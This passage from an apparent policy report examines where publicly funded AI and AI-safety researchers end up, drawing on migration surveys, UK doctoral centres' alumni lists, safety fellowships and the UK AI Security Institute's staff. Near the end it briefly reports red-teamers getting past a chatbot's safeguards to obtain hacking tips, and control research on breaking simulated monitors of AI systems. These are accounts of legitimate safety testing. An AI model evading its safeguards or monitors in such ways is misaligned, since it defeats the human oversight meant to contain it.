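| Living there in 2023 | 75% (classes of 2017–19) | 76% (classes of 2012–14) |

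About three-quarters of these graduates therefore stay for at least five years. The changes between survey rounds are harder to interpret. The ten-year rate rose by 13 points in two years, which seems too large to be a real change in behaviour, and NCSES warns that it has changed how it classifies fields. It's safer to rely on the latest rates than on either trend.

Nationality makes a large difference. Across all science and engineering fields, the five-year rate was 97% for Iranians, 86% for Indians and 83% for Chinese graduates, but only 63% for Europeans, 59% for Canadians and 50% for South Koreans. These figures leave out foreign-born people who already had permanent residence or citizenship when they graduated, as well as Americans who moved abroad.

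Like the British survey, the American one has trouble reaching graduates who leave the country. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, point out that the survey samples only about 10% of past graduates, and that those living abroad are less likely to be sampled and less likely to reply. They instead matched about 800,000 American science and engineering dissertations to their authors' later papers, and counted a graduate as having left if her papers began to carry a foreign address.

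Among graduates who kept publishing, 25% had left the country within 15 years of graduating. Among those who wrote their dissertations on AI, between 20% and 30% had left. A 15-year follow-up can only cover people who graduated by 2009, before the deep learning boom.

These departure rates look higher than those from the government survey. Visa holders made up 59% of new American computing doctorates in 2024. If 24% of them left within ten years and nobody else did, about 14% of all graduates would have left. Part of the gap must come from the longer follow-up and from American citizens who leave. Another part may come from the dissertation study's sample, which includes only people with at least five later papers. This excludes graduates who join a company and stop publishing, and it favours academics, who may be especially likely to move abroad, as they are in Britain.

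This method could be extended to AI safety. Shvadron and colleagues used a language model to sort dissertations by topic, with one category covering AI safety, trust, security and responsible use. They have also used dissertation records to study who funded American science trainees. Combining the two would approximate the departure rate of publicly funded safety researchers, at least those who keep publishing.

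### What graduates planned and what they did

Surveys of intentions are quicker to run than surveys of outcomes, and people often quote them as if they measured outcomes. For foreign students in American science and engineering as a whole, the two results are close. NCSES's *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas* (2026) reports that 75.0% of those who graduated in 2016–19 planned to stay, and a later NCSES survey found 73% of the classes of 2017–19 still in the country in 2023. But only 49.5% had a definite commitment when they graduated. Some who planned to stay must have left, and others who planned to leave must have stayed, in nearly equal numbers.

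The best-known survey of career plans in AI is several years old. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed 254 people with recent AI doctorates from leading American universities. Of these, 80% had planned on a career in American academia and 60% on one in the American private sector (people could name both). At the time of the survey, 76% had a job in one or the other.

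The remaining 24% may not all have left the country, since some could have been working for the American government or looking for work. The plans are also weaker evidence than the jobs, because respondents had to recall them after graduating.

Only 31% of respondents to CSET's survey would consider working for government, compared with 75% for academia and 68% for a large company. Respondents thought government jobs offered less room for growth, a worse professional culture, less interesting technical problems and less control over their research. International graduates mentioned salary and immigration more often than American citizens did. The survey took place before governments set up institutes to test frontier models. These institutes may appeal to people who would have turned down an ordinary civil service job.

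### The fall in arrivals in the AI Index

Stanford HAI reports in its *AI Index Report 2026* that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. The figures measure net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, so they can fall because fewer people arrive, more people leave, or both.

The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies authors and inventors outside China from their papers, datasets and AI models. The net flow into the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. These numbers are twelve-month rolling averages, and they almost certainly mean people per month, because the published values for 2025 are all multiples of one-twelfth. That gives a net gain of about 3,900 people in the peak year and 312 in 2025.

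The same net gain of 312 could result from 1,000 arrivals and 688 departures, or from 10,000 arrivals and 9,688 departures, and these would call for quite different policies. Either way, the gain is tiny next to the 220,520 AI authors and inventors Zeki counts in the United States. The fall is a reason to worry about the future supply of researchers, but it has barely changed the number already there. Some of it may also be temporary, if recent movers have not yet published the papers that would reveal their move.

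Britain gained a net total of about five people a month in 2025, while Canada lost about seven and India about seventeen. By this measure, Britain isn't losing AI talent overall. But Zeki's data don't show who paid for anyone's training, so the people arriving in Britain could be quite different from those whose doctorates it funded.

### Chinese researchers in America, and at DeepSeek

Zeki's data leave out talent in China, so they are a poor guide to the movement that most worries American policymakers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracks 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China, worked or studied at American institutions in 2019, and had a paper at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. Among those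 still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdocs.

Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* seems at first to contradict this. It examined the 223 researchers named on the Chinese company's first five papers in 2025. About a quarter had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and nearly 70% of those now worked in China. An update for the Hoover Institution (2026) adds two papers and brings the total to 356 researchers. Of the 271 whose affiliations could be traced, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Thirteen had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them also went back to China.

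Sheehan and Zhuang began with researchers in America and looked at where they went, so their design can be used to estimate how many people return. The DeepSeek studies can't be used this way because they began with people who had helped write a Chinese company's papers, most of whom were, unsurprisingly, in China. A similar study of Anthropic's papers would probably make it look as though almost nobody ever leaves the United States.

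The DeepSeek studies are better evidence that China can now train frontier researchers itself. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs of this too. Among the authors sampled from NeurIPS, the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. An American policy of retaining foreign students can't affect researchers who never study in the United States.

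### A London job with an American lab

A British graduate who joins Anthropic's London office works for a foreign company, but nearly all of these sources would count her as having stayed. Vitae classifies people by the country they work in, and NCSES by the country they live in. Shvadron and colleagues check whether graduates work in another country. Stanford HAI's net flow changes only when someone crosses a border. These definitions make sense for measuring migration, but in the earlier invented example of 100 graduates, they would miss the 25 people in the London offices of US companies.

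Sheehan and Zhuang are the exception, because they classify people by where their institution is headquartered. A researcher at Google is counted at an American institution whether she works in California, London or Beijing. Their figure of 87 therefore counts researchers by employer, and some of the 87 may have left the United States.

Britain already collects most of the data it would need to count both ways. The Graduate Outcomes survey records each graduate's employer, job title and main duties, and includes some extra questions for UKRI-funded graduates. UKRI could in principle count the computer scientists it had supported who named a frontier lab as their employer, and note which of them worked in Britain. The job descriptions might also identify some safety roles. The numbers for a single year would be very small, so UKRI would probably have to combine several years before publishing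 anything.

Timing is another problem, since a first academic job is often temporary. Hancock and Wakeling recommend a follow-up five years after graduation. They also approached the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry in charge of British AI policy, where officials said they don't use the survey.

### Brain circulation

This section has so far treated departures as losses, but supporters of "brain circulation" argue that emigrants often come home with new skills and contacts, and that even those who stay away share what they learn through papers, collaborations and products. If they are right, the funding country loses less than its stay rate suggests.

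There is good evidence that knowledge travels back to the United States after scientists leave. Shvadron and colleagues studied patents citing the work of American-trained scientists who emigrated. American patent owners accounted for about 70% of the citations to papers written before the move and 50% of those to papers written afterwards, while the destination countries' share rose from 2% to 10%.

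*UK Doctoral Graduates' Contribution to Innovation* (Chen, Lawson and colleagues, 2026) matched 347,838 people with UK doctorates to their papers and to the patents citing those papers. UK-based applicants filed just 6.6% of the patents. That figure covers papers by graduates who never left the UK, so emigration can't be the main explanation. Published research is most useful to countries with companies able to apply it, and the United States has many more such companies than Britain.

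Patents are also a poor measure of what matters for safety. A British government tester can use a published method for detecting deception in a model wherever its inventor lives. But the tester can't learn from a paper what the inventor's employer keeps secret, such as how a lab decided to release a model despite a worrying test result. Britain usually gains that knowledge only if the inventor returns, and then only as much as her confidentiality agreement lets her share.

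The clearest AI case of circulation concerns capability rather than safety. Yang Zhilin earned his first degree at Tsinghua University and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American startups now build on the company's freely available Kimi models. American companies therefore still benefit from the work of a researcher who trained in the United States and left. But they have no say in how Moonshot tests its models, and that is the influence a government concerned with safety norms would want.

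The evidence on how many people return is mixed. Dias Lopes and Hancock found that 58% of British graduates who were abroad six months after their doctorates were still abroad three years later. Of the roughly 42% who had come back, 75% had academic jobs, compared with 56% of those who had never left, which fits the idea that people gain something from going abroad. But the follow-up survey had only 1,855 respondents, and if the usual share had gone abroad, the result is based on about 145 people.

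Return was less common in *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025), a much larger study of scientists in all fields. It followed 97,308 people who began their careers in India. Of the 27,045 who moved abroad, 27% had returned by the end of the data, and more presumably will, since some had left only recently. Those who returned typically did so 12 to 14 years into their careers, which would be the mid-2030s for a safety researcher who started in 2022.

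## Alumni records of public programmes in AI safety

National surveys and migration data can't be used to identify people who trained in AI safety. Alumni lists from doctoral programmes in the subject might be more useful, because everyone on them has a known kind of training and usually some public funding. Britain has several such programmes, but they have published little about where their graduates went. A related programme at Oxford has a longer list of 34 people, which is worth examining entry by entry.

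### Britain's AI training centres

UKRI put £100 million into 16 Centres for Doctoral Training in AI in 2018. In October 2023, just before the AI Safety Summit, it announced £117 million for another 12. Donelan (2024), then the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, told a House of Lords committee that the two rounds together should support up to 1,900 students. That is about £114,000 of public money per student if every place fills. The government also put £37 million into five more centres, bringing the number of new centres to 17 and their expected intake to at least 230 students a year.

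Most of this money isn't spent on safety. Of the 12 centres chosen in 2023, only the one at York has safety in its title. Two others promise dependable robots and trustworthy language technology, and many of the rest apply AI to subjects such as farming, health care and the environment. If the £117 million and the 230 students were shared equally, York would get a little under £10 million and 13 or 14 students a year.

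Companies pay for some of the training. Donelan reported that the £117 million had attracted £71 million from business, public-sector and charity partners, including funding for more than 300 students. UKRI put the figure at £110 million from "all partners", and the difference may be the universities' contributions. The partners include IBM, AstraZeneca and Google.

At a meeting with UKRI in July 2022, representatives of the first 16 centres complained that some companies had made commitments at the start and then not kept them, and that the centres had no way to bring those companies back. They also wanted UKRI to promote students to companies for placements, especially to smaller firms.

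The people who run these centres want closer ties with industry, and Donelan cited high business participation as evidence that the economy needs AI researchers. Counting every move into a company as a public loss therefore applies a standard that the funder doesn't share. UKRI's notes of the 2022 meeting don't mention tracking graduates, so it's hard to tell whether the centres are meeting even the funder's own standard.

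### What the safety centres teach

The centre with the most obviously relevant name is Safe and Trusted AI (STAI), which King's College London runs with Imperial College London. According to STAI CDT's *PhD programme*, the centre concentrates on symbolic AI, which represents a system's knowledge and reasoning in explicit statements. If engineers write a delivery robot's rules in this form, a program can check every sequence of actions the rules allow and prove that none takes the robot onto a railway line. People can also read the rules to see why the robot acted as it did.

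Frontier labs build large language models, which store what they have learned in billions of numbers, with no list of rules for anyone to check. A student who has spent four years on symbolic methods may therefore have less to offer a lab than one who has trained and tested large models. If few STAI graduates join frontier labs, it could be because the labs don't want their skills rather than because the graduates prefer public research.

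The mismatch is probably smaller than the programme's description suggests. STAI CDT's *News* covers student projects on how ChatGPT's answers vary when it writes code, and on "shielding", in which a second program predicts the consequences of a learning agent's next actions and blocks dangerous actions. Imperial College London profiles Francis Rhys Ward, a STAI student who works on manipulation and deception by AI systems, which frontier labs also test for. So some, but not all, of these students would fit easily into a lab's safety team.

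The University of Bath's centre for Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI (ART-AI) brings computer scientists and engineers together with people from the humanities and social sciences. It describes its topics as ranging from algorithms and robot safety to ethics and public policy. ART-AI's *Our Students* lists 74 people who joined between 2019 and 2025, with their research topics. Only two of the topics mention alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. About a dozen more concern explaining, auditing or governing AI systems. Many of the rest use machine learning for other purposes, such as controlling artificial limbs, forecasting the weather or finding unexploded bombs with sonar. Under a narrow definition of safety, most of ART-AI's graduates wouldn't count as safety researchers, whatever jobs they took.

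York's centre, SAINTS, is the closest match by subject. The University of York's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023) describes it as Britain's first and only multidisciplinary PhD programme solely on the safety of AI. It specialises in safety assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use and revising that evidence as the system changes. Students come from law, philosophy, economics and sociology as well as computing.

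SAINTS works mainly on autonomous systems such as robots and vehicles, and judging by its partners, its graduates may go to employers other than frontier labs. One partner, the air traffic control company NATS, says in the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS* that it values the training because regulators have to approve its systems and keep assessing them. The centre has more than thirty partners, including regulators and charities, and some expect to offer jobs to graduates, according to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*.

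At UKRI's 2022 meeting, representatives of the centres said that students were so focused on publications that they lost enthusiasm for the rest of their training. Miserocchi and colleagues found that a paper at a leading conference helps a student get a job at a big technology company, so this focus is understandable. But it weakens the case for assuming that graduates of a "responsible AI" programme have absorbed what it set out to teach.

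Neither STAI nor ART-AI is among the 12 centres that UKRI chose in 2023. Bath has continued to admit students, but in smaller numbers, with seven in 2025 compared with 16 in 2021.

### The destinations they have published

SAINTS has no graduates yet. Its first students started in the 2024–25 academic year, so the earliest will finish in about 2028 if they take the usual four years.

STAI publishes news about individual graduates, and STAI CDT's *People* lists its leaders, students and advisers without giving alumni destinations. Its news stories give at least a rough idea of what seven graduates did next:

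- Patrick Henriksen, the first to finish, had worked on proving that neural networks behave reliably when something disturbs their inputs. STAI CDT (2023) reported that he had joined Safe Intelligence, an Imperial spin-out, to continue that work.
- Mackenzie Jorgensen went to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, to study human oversight of AI systems, according to STAI CDT (2025).
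- Richard Willis took a postdoc on an AISI-funded project about how AI assistants behave when their user's interests conflict with other people's. In STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025), he gives the example of an assistant that could book the earliest doctor's appointment or leave it for someone who is more ill.
- Four others spoke at a retreat in July 2026, as STAI CDT (2026) reported. One had worked in a start-up, one had run a project with money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (a British government research funder), and two had taken postdocs, one of them abroad.

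Two of the seven therefore went to start-ups and five into research, where at least two received further public funding. None joined a frontier lab. STAI's training may suit universities and small British companies better than the labs, but seven people are too few to establish this. STAI took 20 students in 2023. If its earlier intakes were about as large, roughly 60 people joined in its first three years, and most of them should have finished by now. The four speakers at the retreat had also accepted an invitation to talk to current students in England, which someone working in San Francisco is less likely to do.

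ART-AI's record is less detailed, with two notices that name 18 different graduates but don't give their jobs. Its director, Eamonn O'Neill, wrote in his introduction to the centre's 2024–25 annual report that alumni were pursuing careers in both industry and academia. Three of the 18 described their work to ART-AI (2025). Mafalda Ribeiro was developing models for biology at the company InstaDeep, and Elsa Zhong had returned to China as an assistant professor. Tory Frame had become a senior director at the Competition and Markets Authority, the British competition regulator, where her teams monitor the most advanced AI.

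Frame's thesis was about using AI to improve sleep, so she would not appear in any count of safety experts. Her case suggests that the subject of a doctorate can be a poor guide to a graduate's value to government. Few people go straight from a doctorate to such a senior post, so her earlier experience probably mattered too. ART-AI chose these three women for an article marking Ada Lovelace Day, which celebrates women in science, so their careers are weak evidence of where the other graduates went.

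### A count of Oxford's alumni

Oxford's Centre for Doctoral Training in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS) began in 2014 with EPSRC funding, before UKRI created its AI centres. Its students learn machine learning, robotics, computer vision and control. It also teaches courses on verification and on the safety and governance of autonomous systems, but it isn't a safety programme. Its alumni entries are unusually useful because most former students explain in their own words what they did next.

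AIMS CDT's *Alumni of the EPSRC CDT in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems* lists 34 people, of whom 27 give some kind of destination. The table sorts them by the latest job each mentions, including jobs accepted but not yet started.

| Destination | People | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 2 | DeepMind, now Google DeepMind (2) |
| Other industry | 10 | Meta's Reality Labs, Twitter, Waymo UK, Isomorphic Labs, Shell, Exscientia, Optimal Labs, a start-up of the graduate's own, and two unnamed employers |
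| Academia | 13 | Oxford (7), Imperial, Cambridge, the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology, Amsterdam, British Columbia, ETH Zurich |
| Government | 2 | European AI Office, US Army Research Laboratory |
| **Destination stated** | **27** | |
| No destination stated | 7 | |
| **Total** | **34** | |

Among alumni with a known destination, 48% went into academia, 44% into companies of any kind and 7% into government. Only 7% joined a frontier lab.

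Some of these classifications are debatable. The ecologists' institute isn't a university, but the graduate who went there was also about to become a lecturer at Cardiff. One of the seven at Oxford had taken a research master's degree instead of a doctorate. Another graduate worked on "mixed reality" technology but named no employer, and is counted in industry because that seems most likely. Reclassifying one person changes a category's share by about four percentage points.

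The frontier lab figure depends especially on definitions. Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, and Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, belong to Alphabet, as Google DeepMind does. Reality Labs, which mainly makes headsets and similar devices, belongs to Meta, which also trains large general-purpose models. If the three graduates at these companies counted as working for a frontier lab, the total would rise from two to five, or 19% of those with a known destination. The seven people without a stated job add even more uncertainty. Even on the narrower definition, the share of all 34 who joined frontier labs could be from 6% to 26%, depending on whether none or all of the seven did.

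Many former students are missing from the alumni list. AIMS had 12 new students in 2025, according to AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2024/2025*, and one of the alumni remembers a cohort of ten. At ten to 12 a year, 70 to 84 people would have joined from 2014 to 2020, and most of them should have finished. The list covers no more than about half of them. The true share in academia may well be lower than the share on the list, because people who stayed in Oxford are easier to ask for a contribution, and seven of the 13 academics listed stayed there.

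The entries also go out of date. One graduate is looking forward to starting a job in Amsterdam in October 2021, and another has just accepted a post at Twitter, which became X in 2023. Two entries include updates, but most seem to record a first job. Eight of the academics had postdocs or similar temporary posts at Oxford, Imperial or Cambridge, and some have probably left for industry since. Nobody mentions OpenAI or Anthropic, perhaps because many entries date from before those companies were hiring on a large scale in London.

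Not everyone on the list was publicly funded. The graduate who went to Isomorphic Labs had a studentship from Samsung, which he said had no conditions. He benefited from a centre that public money helped to create, but he doesn't clearly meet the definition of a publicly funded researcher. The centre's annual review thanks its partners for helping it fund more students in full, so other students may also have had company money without mentioning it.

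### Whether the Oxford graduates work on safety

The records show even less safety expertise moving into frontier labs than the count of two suggests. The two people who went to DeepMind had written theses on optimization and on training image-recognition systems with artificial data. They may have worked on safety later, but neither entry includes such work.

Only one of the 27 clearly had a safety job under a narrow definition. Jan Brauner, whose thesis title includes the words "AI safety", went to the European AI Office, which oversees the most capable AI models under EU law. About six had safety jobs under a broad definition, including Brauner, three academics working on the reliability of neural networks, a researcher at the US Army laboratory who studies how models represent uncertainty, and the founder of a start-up that detects harmful online content.

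Five other graduates wrote theses on making neural networks robust or proving them robust. Two of them, both among the three academics just mentioned, took university posts and continued closely related work. One moved to medical imaging, another went to design antibodies at a pharmaceutical company, and the fifth gives no destination. At least two of the five stopped working mainly on safety, even in the broad sense, without joining a frontier lab. Debates about labs hiring away safety researchers tend to overlook this kind of loss, although it may be as large as the loss to labs.

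Brauner and the Army researcher are the only two in government, and neither works for the British government. At least six of the 27 (22%) went abroad, including three of the academics and the person who joined Twitter in San Francisco. That share is well above Vitae's 6%, but Vitae's figure covers only UK graduates, while AIMS lists students of all nationalities together.

AIMS also helps to put its students in touch with future employers. One of the DeepMind recruits had interned there during his doctorate, and the graduate who joined Meta had also interned at DeepMind. In 2024–25, AIMS students interned at Apple, Meta, JP Morgan and Spotify, among others. If a student later joins one of these companies, the publicly funded programme may have helped them get the job.

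### Edinburgh's biomedical graduates

The Oxford count may not reflect the effect of some safety training, since a programme in a different field has much the same result. Edinburgh's centre in Biomedical AI, which recruited students from 2019 to 2023, isn't about safety. Its successor, the AI4BI CDT, reports in *Alumni Destinations* that as of autumn 2025, 42% of alumni were in industry, 42% in academia, 11% in research organisations and 5% in health care. Employers include AstraZeneca, Novartis, the National Health Service and several universities.

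The centre doesn't say how many people these percentages cover. The smallest group that fits them is 19, with eight people in industry, eight in academia, two in research organisations and one in health care. A group of 38 would also fit, but 19 seems more likely because the first students arrived in 2019 and some of those listed in Biomedical AI CDT's *Alumni* received their doctorates only in 2025. In a group of 19, a single career change moves a share by about five percentage points.

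With numbers this small, Oxford's 44% in companies and Edinburgh's 42% are effectively the same. Both centres trained people in machine learning when companies were eager to hire them, which could explain the similarity regardless of what either centre taught about safety. Finding out whether safety training changes where people go would require comparing graduates of similar ability and technical background, with and without that training. None of the centres has published enough to do this.

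### Fellowships that train people for safety careers

AIMS's newest students are more interested in safety than its earlier ones. Of the 12 who joined in 2025, at least three say they want to work on AI safety, the governance of AI or interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. One of them, Evzen Wybitul, had already taken part twice in MATS, a research programme in Berkeley, where he worked with a Google DeepMind researcher. If he later joins a lab, he will appear on Oxford's list, but it would be hard to argue that his Oxford doctorate was the reason, because he was interested in safety and had contact with a frontier lab before he started it.

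MATS is one of several fellowships, mostly charity-funded, that give people a few months of training and experience in AI safety or policy. Their results look very different from those of the doctoral centres. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 online profiles from nine of these fellowships, which he chose because he thought they could lead directly to a job. About 80% of the people were still working on AI safety, most of them at non-profit organisations.

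Clay calls this figure directional rather than conclusive. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who worked on safety. He later told a reader that he had no formal definition of safety work. The profiles include people who were still on a fellowship, who would presumably count as working on safety. He also found only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who has left the field has less reason to list it, so the missing alumni may be less likely to work on safety. For example, if the data covered half of all alumni and 60% of the missing half were still in the field, the true figure would be 70%.

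Even a precise version of the 80% figure couldn't be compared directly with the doctoral centres' figures, because it describes what people work on, whereas the centres report what kind of employer they have. An Oxford graduate who proves theorems about neural networks at Imperial is counted under "academia", and so is one who studies healthcare data. The centres' categories also don't include non-profits, where most of the fellows working on safety are, so more than 40% of all the fellows would have no category in the Oxford or Edinburgh figures.

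People who apply for a safety fellowship have usually decided to try a career in safety, while several AIMS alumni say they started their doctorates without knowing what they wanted to study. If 80% of people who already want to work on safety go on to do so, the fellowship may have added very little. Clay says the most important question his data leave open is what fellows would have done without the fellowship, and he asked readers for ideas about how to answer it.

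The same person can also be in both groups. Israel Mason-Williams, a doctoral student associated with STAI, took part in the Talos fellowship, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy. Clay's published results don't show who paid for the fellows' degrees, so the British, American or another government may have funded some of the 647 people's doctorates. Others have no doctorate. In the data, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and the numbers for the nine programmes add up to 665 rather than 647, presumably because some people attended more than one.

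Unlike the doctoral records, the fellowship data give some indication of how many people went to frontier labs. When asked how many fellows worked at the labs, Clay estimated that about 30, or 4.5%, had jobs there outside the safety teams. He gave no figure for the safety teams, so the total is at least about 30 and could be much higher. If he counted none of the 30 as working on safety, they make up between a fifth and a quarter of the roughly 130 fellows who had left the field.

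The argument that moves to labs put safety expertise where companies make decisions depends partly on what the 30 people do there. They may bring useful habits to the teams that build new models, or they may only be helping to make those models more capable. A list of employers doesn't show which. It would help to know how many fellows each lab employs, which teams they joined and whether they later changed teams. A reader who commented on Clay's results asked for much of this information.

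### Other countries, and a better record

Canada, the United States and continental Europe don't appear to have public alumni records for government-funded doctorates in AI safety that match even the small British ones. A British centre admits a named group of students each year and can list them afterwards. American students more often live on assistantships, so many belong to no programme that would publish such a list, which helps to explain the gap in the United States. Grant payroll records such as UMETRICS could in principle fill it.

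British centres could improve their records at little cost. They already know who their students were and what share of each student's funding came from the government. They would need to ask graduates who employs them, which country they work in and whether their job concerns safety, then ask again after five years, as Hancock and Wakeling recommend for the national survey.

UKRI has a reason to act on alumni records soon. It plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI between 2026 and 2030 and to expand its doctoral and fellowship routes, according to National Technology News' *UKRI commits £1.6bn in first AI strategy*. SAINTS would be a good place to start, since its first students aren't due to finish for about two years.

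## Staff records and first-hand accounts: work in government institutes

Very few people in the records so far went into government. Nine new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada did so in 2024, as did two of the Oxford alumni. But a public body that tests AI models needs only a few very skilled people, so small numbers can matter more there than in industry.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-documented government institute employing AI safety researchers. Public records of its staff don't show who paid for their doctorates, so the records are better evidence of what a government gains from employing safety experts than of what it gains from training them.

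### AISI as an employer

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The AI Security Institute (AISI) claims more than 100 technical staff, and the 2025–26 annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), which housed the institute at the time, gives the same figure. AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams, so the newspaper may have counted only the technical staff.

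The AI Security Institute's staff came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford as former employers of its senior staff, but it gives no breakdown, so the share of staff who came from AI labs is unknown. At least some staff trained abroad. Xander Davies, an American who leads the red team (the people who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses), joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Britain presumably did not pay for his degree.

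The government has backed AISI with £360 million, which would last about five and a half years at the institute's stated budget of £66 million a year. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. By 2021, one in ten AI researchers in American industry earned more than $517,300. The New York Times reports that many AISI staff gave up pay packages worth millions.

Civil service pay scales are a likelier cause of the gap than a shortage of money. If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million before pensions and payroll taxes, less than a quarter of the annual budget. Dunton (2026), in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*, reported a salary of up to £174,000 for the director general responsible for AI and emerging technology across the department. That is only 20% above the maximum for AISI's researchers, so a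 large rise would take their pay above that of the senior official in charge.

AISI has had more freedom over hiring than over pay. The civil service normally has to recruit through fair and open competition, whereas AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, explains in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that it let AISI fill certain kinds of specialist job without open competition. Candidates had to pass technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI had to report whom it had hired. The commission has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

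The AI Security Institute (AISI) can employ only a small fraction of the people Britain trains in AI. In October 2026 it advertised eight openings, at least four of which were general calls for expressions of interest. Britain's newest AI training centres expect to admit at least 230 students a year. If AISI replaced half its technical staff every year, it would hire about 50 people annually, many of whom would need experience that new graduates lack.

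### How long people stay

There appear to be no public figures on how long AISI's staff stay or where they go next. The closest source is the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), which names 15 people whom AISI hired without open competition. Seven had research jobs, four worked in software engineering, and the others included a head of testing and a chief information security officer. All 15 had 24-month temporary appointments. The list covers only people at or above the pay or grade of a civil service director, so junior researchers may have different terms.

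The appointment lasts 24 months, though some people will leave early and others may get permanent posts. But some staff described their work to The New York Times as a government "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay long. If the typical stay were two years, about half the technical staff would leave each year, taking with them what they had learned about particular labs and models. The institute would also keep hiring people with recent experience of the labs, which is valuable because knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly.

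The leaders' moves are easier to follow. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Oliver Ilott, AISI's founding director, became interim director general for AI at DSIT in 2025, and that Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him at AISI. Ilott now runs the AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Beaumont returned to GCHQ after about a year. His successor at AISI is Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and long-standing government adviser who helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

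Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became AISI's chief technology officer. From August 2025 she was also the prime minister's AI adviser and split her time between the two jobs, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025). She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she would stay on as vice-chair and as an adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

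None of these three went from AISI to a frontier lab, and two stayed in government full-time. But Ilott and Beaumont were already government officials when they joined, so their moves are weak evidence of what a machine learning engineer does when a 24-month appointment ends.

### Geoffrey Irving's move out of a lab

Geoffrey Irving's career is closer to that of the technical staff. He left DeepMind to join AISI as a research director, officially starting in April 2024, and later became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he announced that he would soon leave for family reasons and return to the San Francisco Bay Area. He plans to start an alignment research nonprofit there and remain an adviser to AISI.

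When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed most of the safety work he would want to do fitted better inside an AI company, which has deeper access to frontier models and can work at a larger scale. He now calls this "a bad take".

He accepts that some research is easiest inside a company, such as experiments that need reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at full scale or complete access to the inner workings of the most capable models. But he argues that people who work at a lab easily come to see such research as the part of the field that matters. Together with cultural preferences and some groupthink, this keeps the companies' safety work within a fairly narrow range of strategies. Those strategies may not be enough, and independent organisations could try others.

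If he is right, a public funder has a reason to keep some safety researchers outside the labs even when the labs are better equipped. His claim would also weaken the view that a graduate can do more for the public inside a lab, at least through research. The graduate might still have more influence there over whether the company releases a model.

Irving has a stake in the argument, since the same post invites experienced researchers to apply for his old job and he is about to run the kind of organisation he says the field needs. But he is criticising a view he once held, and few people have led safety research both in a lab and in government. His account is good evidence that a capable researcher inside a lab can underrate what is possible elsewhere. Testing whether the labs' work is narrow would require comparing the topics their safety teams study with those that independent groups study.

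Irving's own example is AI control, which means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. When AISI began this research, no developer had such defences in place, so its researchers built simulated ones and tried to break them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. Research outside the labs may therefore have been ahead of the labs' practice. However, Irving doesn't claim that AISI's work led the companies to act, and other groups were studying the same problem.

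### What the government gets

AISI mainly tests models, often before release. DSIT says it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced ones, and The New York Times reports that it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it examined. Davies's team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. This gives AISI direct influence over a lab, though the company decides how much to change.

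The institute can also work fast. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public for fear that the model could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. A ministry that had to find and hire testers after each announcement could not have released findings that quickly.

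Technical staff also help write international agreements. In Irving's first few days at AISI, officials asked him to check the wording of the Seoul Commitments for technical accuracy. The commitments are voluntary safety promises that AI companies made in 2024, and those companies included Google, which owns Irving's former employer. Officials asked him because he had worked at a lab, but such connections also worry critics of movement between labs and government.

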